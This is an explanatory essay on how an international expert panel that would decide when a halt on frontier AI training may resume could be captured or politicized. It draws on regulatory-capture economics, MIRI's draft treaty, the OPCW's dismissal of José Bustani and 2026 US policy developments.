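# Capture and politicization of an expert body that decides when frontier AI training may resume

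## What the expert body would decide and who would want to steer it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Its developer, a company or state project, trains it by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips process text, code and other data, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve. A halt on frontier training is an agreed stop to training runs above a set scale or capability. People could still use existing models.

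Governments that agreed to halt frontier AI training would also need a way to end the halt. They could let an expert body, an international panel of specialists with its own staff, decide when some or all of the training may resume. This resumption decision would mean a great deal of money for some companies and power for some states, and some researchers think human survival depends on it. Outsiders would therefore try to steer the panel. Capture means that an interested party succeeds in bending the panel's rulings, and politicization means that political aims replace evidence in its work. No such body existed in December 2026, but many of the people who would want to influence one have already stated their aims publicly.

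### What stops, and what would start again

A halt needs a limit that inspectors can check, such as a cap on the computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that measures this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects catastrophe from superhuman AI built with present methods. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. This ceiling is low enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about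 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The panel would usually have to specify which training may resume: one named developer's next run, a class of narrow systems such as medical models, or everything below a new and higher ceiling. It would have to set that ceiling, and raising the exponent by one would admit runs ten times as large. It would also attach conditions. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes what a developer would have to provide for a mid-sized run even during the halt: a report with the code, the data and the estimated computation, supervised access for the monitors, and acceptance that they may pause the run if their findings alarm them. A panel that allowed larger runs would presumably ask for at least as much. Developers could use these details to gain an advantage without attracting much notice. One that loses the argument over the ceiling may still win an exemption for "specialised"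 training, or a security rule so expensive that smaller rivals cannot meet it.

Leaving the rules alone would be a decision too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, as training methods improve. If that continued during a halt, a run of 10²⁴ operations would after two years achieve what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. A panel that never touched the number would be loosening the halt year by year. (The draft would restrict research into training methods for this reason.)

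Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the restrictions. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, should have a record of success over years, and experts should agree that its methods would hold for superhuman systems. There should also be strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project to continue the work. None of these conditions can be measured directly, so someone has to judge whether experts agree and whose agreement counts.

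That need for judgement is one reason to turn to experts. Another is speed. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. A minister who had to rule on training runs every few months would end up relying on specialists anyway. The stronger reason is probably distrust between states. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and would not require trust. Washington and Beijing would not take each other's word that training had become safe, but both might accept the finding of a panel they had set up together. Governments may also like having someone else to blame for the decision.

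### Capture, politicization and what resembles them

Suppose the panel lets a developer resume training, and the new model does serious harm. The harm alone would not show whether the ruling resulted from honest error, ordinary lobbying or capture. In an honest error, the members weighed all the evidence they had, but it pointed the wrong way, and better evidence would have changed the ruling. In ordinary lobbying, the developer argued hard for a restart in filings that its critics could read and answer. A panel that refused to hear from companies would know less about their models than it should. In capture, the developer's own actions reduced the panel's freedom to refuse, for instance because the developer helped choose the members, offered them jobs afterwards or controlled what they could see. The rulings then lean towards the developer and away from the public interest.

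Politicization usually starts with governments or factions, which choose experts for their likely answers or decide on a finding before looking for evidence. Governments are entitled to decide how much risk their citizens should bear, and a panel of engineers has no special competence in that question. The problem arises when the panel's report presents a government's preference as a technical result. Capture and politicization can also coincide, as when a state pressures its own appointee to help its national champion.

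Fear of blame can make a panel refuse everything without any outside pressure, so it is neither capture nor politicization, though it can look like either. Panel members would know that they would be blamed for a disaster after a restart, while nobody could identify a patient who would have lived if a better model had arrived two years sooner. Drug regulators face the same imbalance. A party that profits from delay can still exploit this fear by reminding nervous members at every meeting that they would be blamed for a mistake.

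### Too early, or too late

The panel could allow a restart before it is safe, and that mistake would be hard to undo. Once a developer has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm in ordinary use, governments have to control every use of it as well as any further training. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early. Thieves can also copy a trained model's files.

The panel could also keep the halt in place after the reasons for it have gone. A long halt isn't necessarily a sign of this, since Scher and colleagues think that a justified halt might last decades and that five years might not be enough. But they acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, burden industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, because it concentrates chips in monitored facilities and tracks researchers. A needless halt would do all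 of this for no benefit. It might also lead governments to abandon the agreement. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the danger of a covert project elsewhere against the danger of leaving the agreement and building superhuman AI themselves. Leaders would have less reason to stay once the halt had lost its justification, and if they left, no panel would oversee the restart.

In principle, the members could lift an overlong halt at their next meeting, but they could not recall a dangerous model. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before a restart, but it also lets a party that gains from delay sound prudent whenever it asks for another study. A party that wants to resume can always argue that a rival may be training in secret.

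The reasons for a halt may also change while it lasts. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because of misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue aims of their own. But they expect support from people who worry more about mass unemployment or concentrated power, and they accept that leaders may add those problems to the conditions for lifting the halt. Governments could legitimately extend a halt for these reasons if they did so openly. But if a panel's sponsors wanted time to deal with unemployment, and the panel therefore reported the original danger as unresolved, it would have become politicized.

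### Who would push, and in which direction

A developer's most obvious interest is in an early restart, because new models keep its customers and support its valuation. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was widely expected to file soon for a share sale that would value it at $2 trillion. Yet that same month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, endorsed a potential pause. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have offered the explanation that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. During a halt, the company with the best model can keep selling it while no rival may train a better one, so this form of capture works through strict rules rather than the lax ones most people would look for.

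The charge is an inference from incentives, and some of the people who make it have their own investments at stake. Olson noted that Gavin Baker, another technology investor, thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, surely meant what he proposed, and that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Such testimony would be awkward for a panel, because a witness can sincerely believe in a proposal and still be arguing for his company's interests. A developer's position would not stay fixed either. A leader that favoured the halt in its first year might oppose it once competitors had reached the permitted ceiling. A trailing company could want training to resume immediately, so that it had a chance to overtake the leader, or only after a halt just long enough for it to catch up.

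States face a similar calculation, with military stakes. The United States leads, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up that lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thinks this way would want any halt to be short. Bessent also judged that China was "probably many years behind" with its own AI chips. If he is right, a long halt would suit Beijing, which could build up its chip industry while American models did not advance, and Beijing might then favour a restart once its chips were ready. But a leading state might instead prolong a halt that kept its rival's chips under inspection, and a state in second place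 might reject a halt that would make its rank permanent.

Public statements reveal little about motives. Amodei wrote on 6 December 2026 that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone, but that both should join a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China. He rated the chances of such a pause as "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Two days later Beijing called for global regulation of the AI sector, Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) reported. A government might make that call because it fears the technology or because it is behind.

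A person's ideology does not reliably predict whether they would want a halt to continue. People who share MIRI's view of the danger would mostly favour a long halt, and a panel member who held that view might never accept any evidence as sufficient to end it. But someone just as afraid of AI could press for an early restart, arguing that a secret project was close to succeeding and that a careful developer should get there first. On the other side, Baker has said that he does not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". Someone who shares that concern would normally oppose a halt administered by a handful of governments, but might prefer to keep it in place if the panel proposed to let only one licensed project resume. Any faction that wanted to prolong a halt could also appeal to public opinion. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*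 (2026) reported a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good.

### What existed in December 2026

The main American arrangement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

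- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump said the companies should police themselves and called the accord morally binding.

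The six companies set dates only in December, when they promised to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord doesn't pause any training, so nobody has to decide when training may resume. It matters here because it shows that companies hold the power over expert judgement by default, since each hires the outsider who will judge it.

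Government bodies were no closer to the role. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Trump also said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not name possible members. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift shows how close a developer's leaders can be to the person who would appoint such a board,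 though it proves nothing about the board itself, which does not exist.

The United States and China discussed AI but set up little to govern it jointly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November, according to Bessent, their presidents agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. Neither agreement limits training. The closest things to a panel that decides when training may resume were only proposals. They included the MIRI draft, whose technical body would adjust the training limits subject to a US–China veto, as well as Wagman's pact and a US standards body.

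Anyone who wanted to steer a real panel could begin before it first met, by influencing how its members are appointed and dismissed. They could also use its funding, since somebody has to pay for the staff and the testing, or the jobs, shares and friendships that tie specialists to the companies they judge. Developers and states have further influence because they hold most of the evidence. Whoever sets the agenda and words the test for resuming training can narrow the choice before the members debate it. Some members will also arrive with convictions that could sway them without any outside influence. Finally, people could steer the outcome through the vote itself and the rules for blocking, reviewing or overturning it.

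## Why regulators are captured and how capture is proved

In 1971, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and profit from it. Economists had mainly explained regulation as the government's remedy for market failures such as monopoly and pollution, but that view lost ground after his article. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now associate him with the idea.

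### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Companies lack the government's power to forbid people to do things. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political influence would try to use that power, above all to keep out new rivals. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. An industry might also seek subsidies, fixed prices or measures against competing products. The drawback of a cash subsidy is that newcomers would enter the industry and share the money. In his example, American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

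A halt that kept newcomers away from the frontier would be the same kind of favour. By Stigler's reasoning, the leading developers should value it more than a subsidy that their rivals could also claim.

Voters outnumber any industry, so Stigler had to explain why they tolerate capture. He drew on Mancur Olson, an economist who studied when groups manage to act on a common interest. ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago, summarises Olson's lesson as being that a compact group of producers will organise better than a scattered public. Suppose that an early restart is worth $10 billion to five developers and does $20 billion of harm, spread evenly over eight billion people. Each developer gains $2 billion and can easily afford lawyers, studies and lobbyists, while each member of the public loses $2.50, too little to justify an hour spent reading the draft ruling.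 People also benefit from a good ruling whether or not they helped to fight for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Developers have the same reason, but with $2 billion at stake, any one of them might willingly pay for the whole lobbying effort.

Frontier AI fits this picture imperfectly. Someone who thinks a premature restart might kill her stands to lose far more than $2.50. But her letter alone would hardly change the panel's ruling, and people who doubt the danger have no reason to write. The likely result is a small, committed opposition and a large public with mild views. Stigler expected political systems to act on strong preferences and disregard mild ones, even those of a majority. If he was right, a poll in which 55% of Americans favour slowing AI development puts little pressure on anyone.

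Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits where trucks competed with them, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher in states with more farm trucks, longer railway hauls (over which trucks competed poorly) and better roads. These three factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A similar test on the licensing of barbers, lawyers and other occupations gave weaker results, and more than half of its estimates were statistically insignificant.

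Stigler wrote that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways it regulated made as little sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he argued, one would have to change its political support and reward the commissioners on some basis other than their usefulness to the railways.

### The price of a hidden finding

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how large such a reward would have to be. (They published a journal version with the same main results in 1991.) Their model has a firm, an agency that supervises it and a legislature that relies on the agency for information. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. The legislature pays the firm's costs, so a firm with cheap technology can profit by passing it off as expensive.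 The agency investigates and discovers either the truth or nothing. It has proof of whatever it discovers and cannot forge a finding, but it can hide one and report that it found nothing.

Suppose the agency has discovered that the technology is cheap. If it reports this, the firm loses its extra profit, which we can call R. The firm would therefore spend up to R on the agency's silence. Some of that money is wasted, however, because an official values a favour at less than it costs the firm. Cash exposes both sides to prosecution, a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than its price, and the official may dislike betraying the public. If the firm must spend 1 + k dollars to give the official one dollar's worth of benefit, its best offer is worth R/(1 + k) to her. The legislature has to make an honest report worth at least that much more to her than silence:

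reward for honesty ≥ R / (1 + k)

The same reasoning applies to a panel whose staff find a dangerous capability in a developer's latest model and could either report it or call the tests inconclusive. Say that an earlier restart is worth $10 billion to the developer, which is half of one per cent of the $2 trillion valuation that investors expected for Anthropic in September 2026. With k = 1, half of whatever the developer spends is wasted, and the official would need a reward of $5 billion for her honesty. No government will pay that. (On a panel with many members the sum depends on the voting rule, and a bribe that falls due only if the member's vote proves decisive could cost the developer far less.)

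The designers have to work on the other two quantities. They can raise k, so that influence costs more, or lower R, so that members have less to sell. With invented figures, the arithmetic looks like this:

| What silence is worth to the developer (R) | What one dollar of benefit to the official costs the developer (1 + k) | Reward needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2 | $5 billion |
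| $10 billion | $200 | $50 million |
| $100 million | $2 | $50 million |
| $100 million | $200 | $500,000 |

A hundredfold improvement in either quantity still leaves a reward far above any public salary, so the designers would need to improve both. R falls if somebody else is likely to find the same fault. If a second team has a 90% chance of exposing it, silence is worth about a tenth as much. R also falls if each ruling permits only a small step. Laffont and Tirole's remedy similarly reduces what a dishonest firm can gain. Their legislature gives the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, and the public pays more as a result. The drawback of restarting training in small steps would be delay. Laffont and Tirole compare actual collusion to the tip of an iceberg, whose larger, hidden part is all the rules that exist only because collusion is possible.

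An incorruptible member has a very large k, and most of the scientists whom governments would appoint are probably closer to that than to k = 1, but nobody can tell a person's k from a CV. Outright bribes are the least common method on Laffont and Tirole's list, which also includes the hope of a later job, friendships, donations to the politicians who oversee the agency, and a tacit promise not to criticise the agency in public. One could add agenda setting, which specialists interviewed about industry influence on AI policy often mention.

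In Laffont and Tirole's model, pressures from rival interest groups add up rather than cancel out. The firm gains if the agency hides evidence that its technology is cheap. Environmentalists, who want the firm to produce less because its output pollutes, gain if the agency hides evidence that the technology is expensive, since a legislature that remains uncertain will order less output. The legislature must therefore reward the agency for honest reporting in both cases. On a resumption panel, a developer would gain if the staff hid signs of danger, and a faction that wanted the halt to last would gain if they hid signs of safety. People who only want a correct ruling gain nothing from the staff's silence, and in the model they have no influence of this kind.

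In Laffont and Tirole's model, stronger environmentalists leave the firm with higher profits, because the legislature raises output in the uncertain case to give the environmentalists less to gain from silence. This result probably does not carry over to a training halt, because it assumes that the firm cannot be shut down. Laffont and Tirole warn that stronger environmentalists may well hurt the firm once closure is possible. A halt is a closure, so a faction that wanted to prolong it could do developers a great deal of harm.

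### Threats

Unlike refusing a bribe, defying a threat can leave an official worse off. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) showed that pressure groups able to harass policymakers can get bad policies even from honest and able ones. An appointments committee would not prevent this by screening candidates for greed.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models how a group can influence an official by combining bribes with threats. The title means "silver or lead?", the question Colombian drug cartels put to judges. In the model, the group asks an official for a favour that would trouble her conscience or risk discovery, offers her a bribe if she agrees, and threatens to punish her if she refuses. To use invented numbers, suppose she earns $400,000 and would need $300,000 to make up for the guilt or risk of the corrupt act. Without a threat, the group has to pay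 her the full $300,000. If it can also threaten her with $200,000 worth of harm, a $100,000 bribe is enough, because she ends up with the equivalent of $200,000 whether she agrees (her salary plus the bribe, minus $300,000 for the guilt or risk) or refuses (her salary minus the harm).

The official loses either way, and sensible candidates foresee it. A person who can earn $300,000 elsewhere would take the job at $400,000, but not if she expects to end up with $200,000. So threats drive away the most able candidates first, including people who would never have taken a bribe. A higher salary would bring some of them back, but at any given salary the body will have weaker members than it would without threats. Dal Bó and colleagues also find that groups stop bothering an official who controls too little to be worth the effort, which is a second argument for limiting what members control.

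Their evidence comes from individual cases. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors, and within two months two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. In richer and safer countries, they expect lawsuits and press campaigns to put similar pressure on officials. The case closest to an expert body is Argentina's central bank, where commercial banks found it easy to take their regulators to court. During the economic collapse of 2002 the central bank's president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because he was struggling to attract distinguished professionals to the board. Congress refused, and he resigned.

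Scientists on a resumption panel might face a developer's lawsuit, a tax inquiry by their own government or a newspaper series about their old emails. Immunity from prosecution would protect honest members from invented charges, but it would also protect corrupt members from real ones. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that immunity reduces corruption where courts are weak. This finding is hard to apply to a whole international panel, because its members would come from countries with very different courts. In 2003, Dal Bó and Di Tella suggested other defences, such as making harassment harder, making office more rewarding, and ignoring hostile press reports about an official's private life.

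### What counts as proof

These models explain why capture might happen, but they do not prove that it did. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that scholars and columnists have been far too quick to claim that it did. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the Commission grew, the more it would take the railways' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the Commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted.

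By their definition, an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly or consistently directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. They accept that a union or an activist group could do the same. Someone who alleges capture should therefore start with an account of the public interest that critics could show to be mistaken, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the interested party. The accuser should also show that the party intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

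Under this standard, showing that an industry benefited from a regulation is not enough to prove capture. Stigler had advised researchers to deduce a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, objected that every regulation makes somebody richer, so researchers who look for winners will always find some. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the best American example of capture, does not fully meet the standard, because Carpenter and Moss find proof that airlines brought about its policy elusive.

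A regulator can make decisions that benefit established companies without being captured by them. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Existing stations gained, because new rivals had nowhere to broadcast, and later writers treated the refusal as a classic case of capture. But when David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records, they found essentially no evidence of it, according to Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, since it kept costs down and reception good. A panel that refused to lift a halt on AI training would also protect the leading developers, whatever its reasons. In a complex industry, rulings can also lean towards companies for innocent reasons, because the regulator depends on them for specialised information.

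An invented ruling shows how the test would work. The governments' agreement allows a training run above the ceiling once two independent teams have tested and passed the developer's safeguards. A developer called Northgate applies. One team passes its safeguards, and the other reports that it could not finish testing them. The panel approves the run by nine votes to six, Northgate's shares jump, and a newspaper declares the panel captured.

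The agreement itself can serve as the account of the public interest. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter similarly proposes judging regulators against the laws that elected politicians have passed. By that measure the approval was wrong, because the agreement required two teams to pass Northgate and only one had, although a critic might answer that the two-team rule was a poor guide to safety. Whether policy shifted depends on the panel's earlier rulings. If the panel had turned away two other developers with unfinished tests, it gave Northgate special treatment. If it had always accepted one pass and one incomplete report, it had been ignoring the agreement for years, and Northgate's approval did not change its policy.

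Carpenter and Moss's third requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose investigators find messages in which Northgate's head of policy offered the chair of the testing committee a research post and asked her to count the unfinished tests as a pass. Suppose also that a week later she changed the draft ruling and won over the undecided members. That would meet the requirement. If the change was already in the draft before the offer arrived, Northgate tried to capture the panel, but the approval doesn't show that it succeeded. If there are no messages, the newspaper has shown only that Northgate had a motive and made money.

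Even with the messages, a single ruling would not meet the definition, which requires a repeated or consistent pattern. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, and they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. That is reasonable for historians but harder to accept for a panel that might rule only a few times and could not take back a dangerous approval. The panel's sponsors would do better to set two thresholds, requiring full proof before they call the panel captured but much weaker evidence, such as the job offer alone, to reopen a ruling.

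The right response to proven capture depends partly on how much harm it does. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the public remains better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it does not. In the simplest version, capture is weak while the regulation's benefits exceed its costs plus the loss from capture. If the benefits are 100, the costs 40 and the loss 20, the public still gains 40, and the sensible response is to repair the agency. If the loss is 70, the public would be better off without the regulation. Where an industry has captured its regulator to loosen the rules, the remedy may be to replace the agency and keep the regulation, as the US government did with the Minerals Management Service after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

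Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and most of the agencies in their book seem to suffer from the weak kind at worst. But those agencies issue many decisions, and their benefits build up over the years, so one corrupt ruling rarely outweighs them. If a resumption panel wrongly approved a training run that ended in catastrophe, the harm could exceed all the good the panel had ever done.

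### Capture as an accusation

People arguing publicly about AI regulation often use the word "capture" more loosely. The Axios reporter Bradley Olson wrote in September 2026 that David Sacks and other senior officials in the Trump administration had repeatedly dismissed calls for regulation as a classic attempt at regulatory capture. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley specifically meant that a slowdown would freeze the leading developers' advantage, a mechanism that fits Stigler's theory. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, however, they had identified only a motive, because no government had adopted a slowdown and so there was no shift in policy to explain. Their charge is best read as a prediction about what a halt would do, and it is fair to raise it before anyone designs the panel.

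Some supporters of regulation answer that the charge of capture serves companies that would rather have no rules. According to Olson, the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and adapt, and some American companies already use Chinese ones to save money. Controls on frontier AI could lead to restrictions on those models, so these companies have interests to protect too. But if a commercial motive is not enough to discredit a developer that asks for a pause, it is not enough to discredit an investor who opposes one. Better evidence would be that a person's position changed when her investments did.

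In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) asked interest groups that had taken part in making 41 regulations and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether industry had captured the process. She gave them all the same definition of capture, but groups that had worked on the same rule disagreed, and those that had failed to get their way were more likely to say yes. Yackee suggests that groups may use the label strategically, to discredit rules they dislike. It could also be that the losers have the best reason to notice when an industry really has captured a rulemaking. The disagreements show that some groups were wrong, but not which ones. A resumption panel should expect the accusation after every ruling, from developers when it refuses and from their critics when it approves.

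A rule can protect both the public and big companies, though accusers tend to assume it must do one or the other. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts two examples from Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further. The FDA requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Sacks and Gurley could therefore be right that a halt would entrench the leading companies, and the halt could still be worth having. Economists call the alliances behind such rules "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers who profited from a ban on alcohol and the preachers who sincerely wanted one.

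### The case against a single regulator

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, has a broader objection to a central government regulator for AI, which does not depend on what the leading developers want. He accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers might capture such a regulator, often without corruption, because regulators of a difficult technology tend to defer to the people who understand it. He is at least as worried about capture by groups that stand to lose from AI, such as schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies. A central regulator would give them a single place to lobby to slow AI down. Lawyers, for instance, could ask for a rule that a licensed lawyer must check any legal advice an AI system gives. Ball says technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent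 decades, so the other groups may be the greater danger.

Ball thinks that legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, because they are political, and that a technical agency gives politicians a way to avoid them. He also doubts that a government agency would keep up with the technology, receive enough money or win the trust of companies that must hand over their secrets. He proposes a market in regulators instead. Governments would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers could choose to join one. Developers that met their chosen body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. He argues that competition between these bodies would have the benefits it has elsewhere. He concedes that this market would solve the political problems only imperfectly, and that interest groups would threaten any form of AI regulation.

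His worry about outside groups applies fully to a resumption panel. Each profession that expected AI to replace its members would have a reason to ask for another year of the halt, and would need to persuade only the panel.

Moss and Carpenter, writing eleven years before Ball, offer a partial answer. Regulators differ in how well they resist capture, which suggests that design matters. Judicial review, public comment on draft rules, independent experts and officials assigned to argue the opposing case all seem to help. On this view, the risk of capture is a reason to build such defences into a central body but does not settle whether to have one. Ball could reply that these defences come mostly from American agencies that had decades to develop them, while an AI regulator would start from nothing.

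Competition between regulators has its own weakness, because companies can choose the most lenient one. Banks have at times picked their legal form to get the most lenient supervisor, and Carpenter and Moss count this among the ways an industry wears down its regulation. A developer that could choose its certifier could do the same. Ball foresees a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards against it, including government oversight of the private certifiers. These might be enough for his purpose, which is to raise the standard of care among companies that continue training. A halt is more fragile, because if any one of ten bodies could permit a restart, a single approval would end the halt even if the other nine refused.

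So the decision to resume probably has to rest with one body, or with several that must all agree. Ball's argument about politics still applies. Governments could themselves decide how much unemployment or danger they will tolerate, and write those limits into the agreement. The panel would then rule only on whether a developer's safeguards meet the limits, and a profession that wanted protection from AI would have to make its case to elected politicians.

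## Who appoints and dismisses the members

Changing who sits on a panel is often easier than changing the members' minds. A government that chooses the members can pick people whose answers it already knows, so it doesn't need to influence them later. A government without that power may still be able to reject other people's candidates, leave seats empty, refuse a member a second term or dismiss a member. A state can take some of these steps alone, while others need a partner or a majority. Some would prolong a halt and others would help to end it, and the appointment rules in MIRI's draft treaty are detailed enough to show which.

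### Two governments and one Director-General

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Under Article III, the Council appoints a Director-General, whom it can recall, for a four-year term that is renewable once. The Council also decides overall policy and adopts the budget. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, which is the closest thing in the draft to a panel that decides when training may resume, though it has no group of experts who vote. The Director-General creates and disbands the body's divisions, judges which kinds of training are safe enough to exempt from the ceiling, and proposes changes to the ceiling. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

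Suppose that in her third year a Director-General concludes that developers could safely train medical models above the ceiling. Washington agrees, but Beijing does not. Beijing can veto the exemption, and Article III does not oblige it to give a reason. It may not need the veto, because the Council acts by consensus and Beijing alone can deny her a second term. She will know this when she decides whether to propose the exemption. Washington can also block her reappointment. Recall is less of a threat because it presumably needs both governments, so neither could remove her alone before her term ends. She would have much less to fear in her second term, which cannot be renewed.

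The draft requires written approval for mid-sized runs from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either government can block a run. This veto strongly favours the halt for single runs, but it can have the opposite effect for the ceiling. If better methods make smaller runs dangerous, the Director-General can lower the ceiling at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A government whose developers profit from the old ceiling can therefore restore it by withholding consent. Since a fixed ceiling allows more capable models every year, that government could, over time, get much of what it wants from a restart without asking for one.

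The Director-General has no protection when the two governments agree, because together they can recall her, appoint someone more compliant and amend the treaty. Her independence would depend on their rivalry, but a restart that admitted only the leading American and Chinese developers might suit them both. Other countries would bear the danger, but they could join the Council's discussions only by invitation and would have no vote. MIRI acknowledges that the Council may never grow beyond its first two members.

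The Director-General's office could also stay empty. Article III has no rule for a vacancy, so either government could prolong one by rejecting every candidate. Because threshold changes go through the Director-General, nobody could propose any during that time.

Scher and colleagues explain that decision-making power in their draft "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". The United States and China lead in AI, no agreement would work without both, and a small council can change the rules quickly. If neither country could control the technical body, it might never be created, or it might soon lose its most important members, since the draft lets any party withdraw on twelve months' notice.

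This is a good argument for giving both powers a veto over rulings, but a much weaker one for letting them decide whether the Director-General, who reports the evidence, keeps her job. If Beijing vetoes an exemption she has recommended, everyone involved can see that a government overrode the experts. If she drops the recommendation because she wants a second term, a political choice looks like a technical finding. The two powers could keep the veto and give up control over her renewal and recall, losing only their more covert influence.

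### Dismissed in The Hague, replaced in Geneva

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the worldwide ban on those weapons, also gives its Director-General a four-year term with one possible renewal. Its first, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, was unanimously re-elected in May 2000. Early in 2002 the United States set out to remove him, accusing him of mismanagement and of acting without consulting governments. Bustani said Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty because OPCW inspections there would have weakened the case for war. On 22 April 2002 a special conference of member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7. Another 43 governments abstained, and because abstentions did not count, about a third of the membership was enough to remove him.

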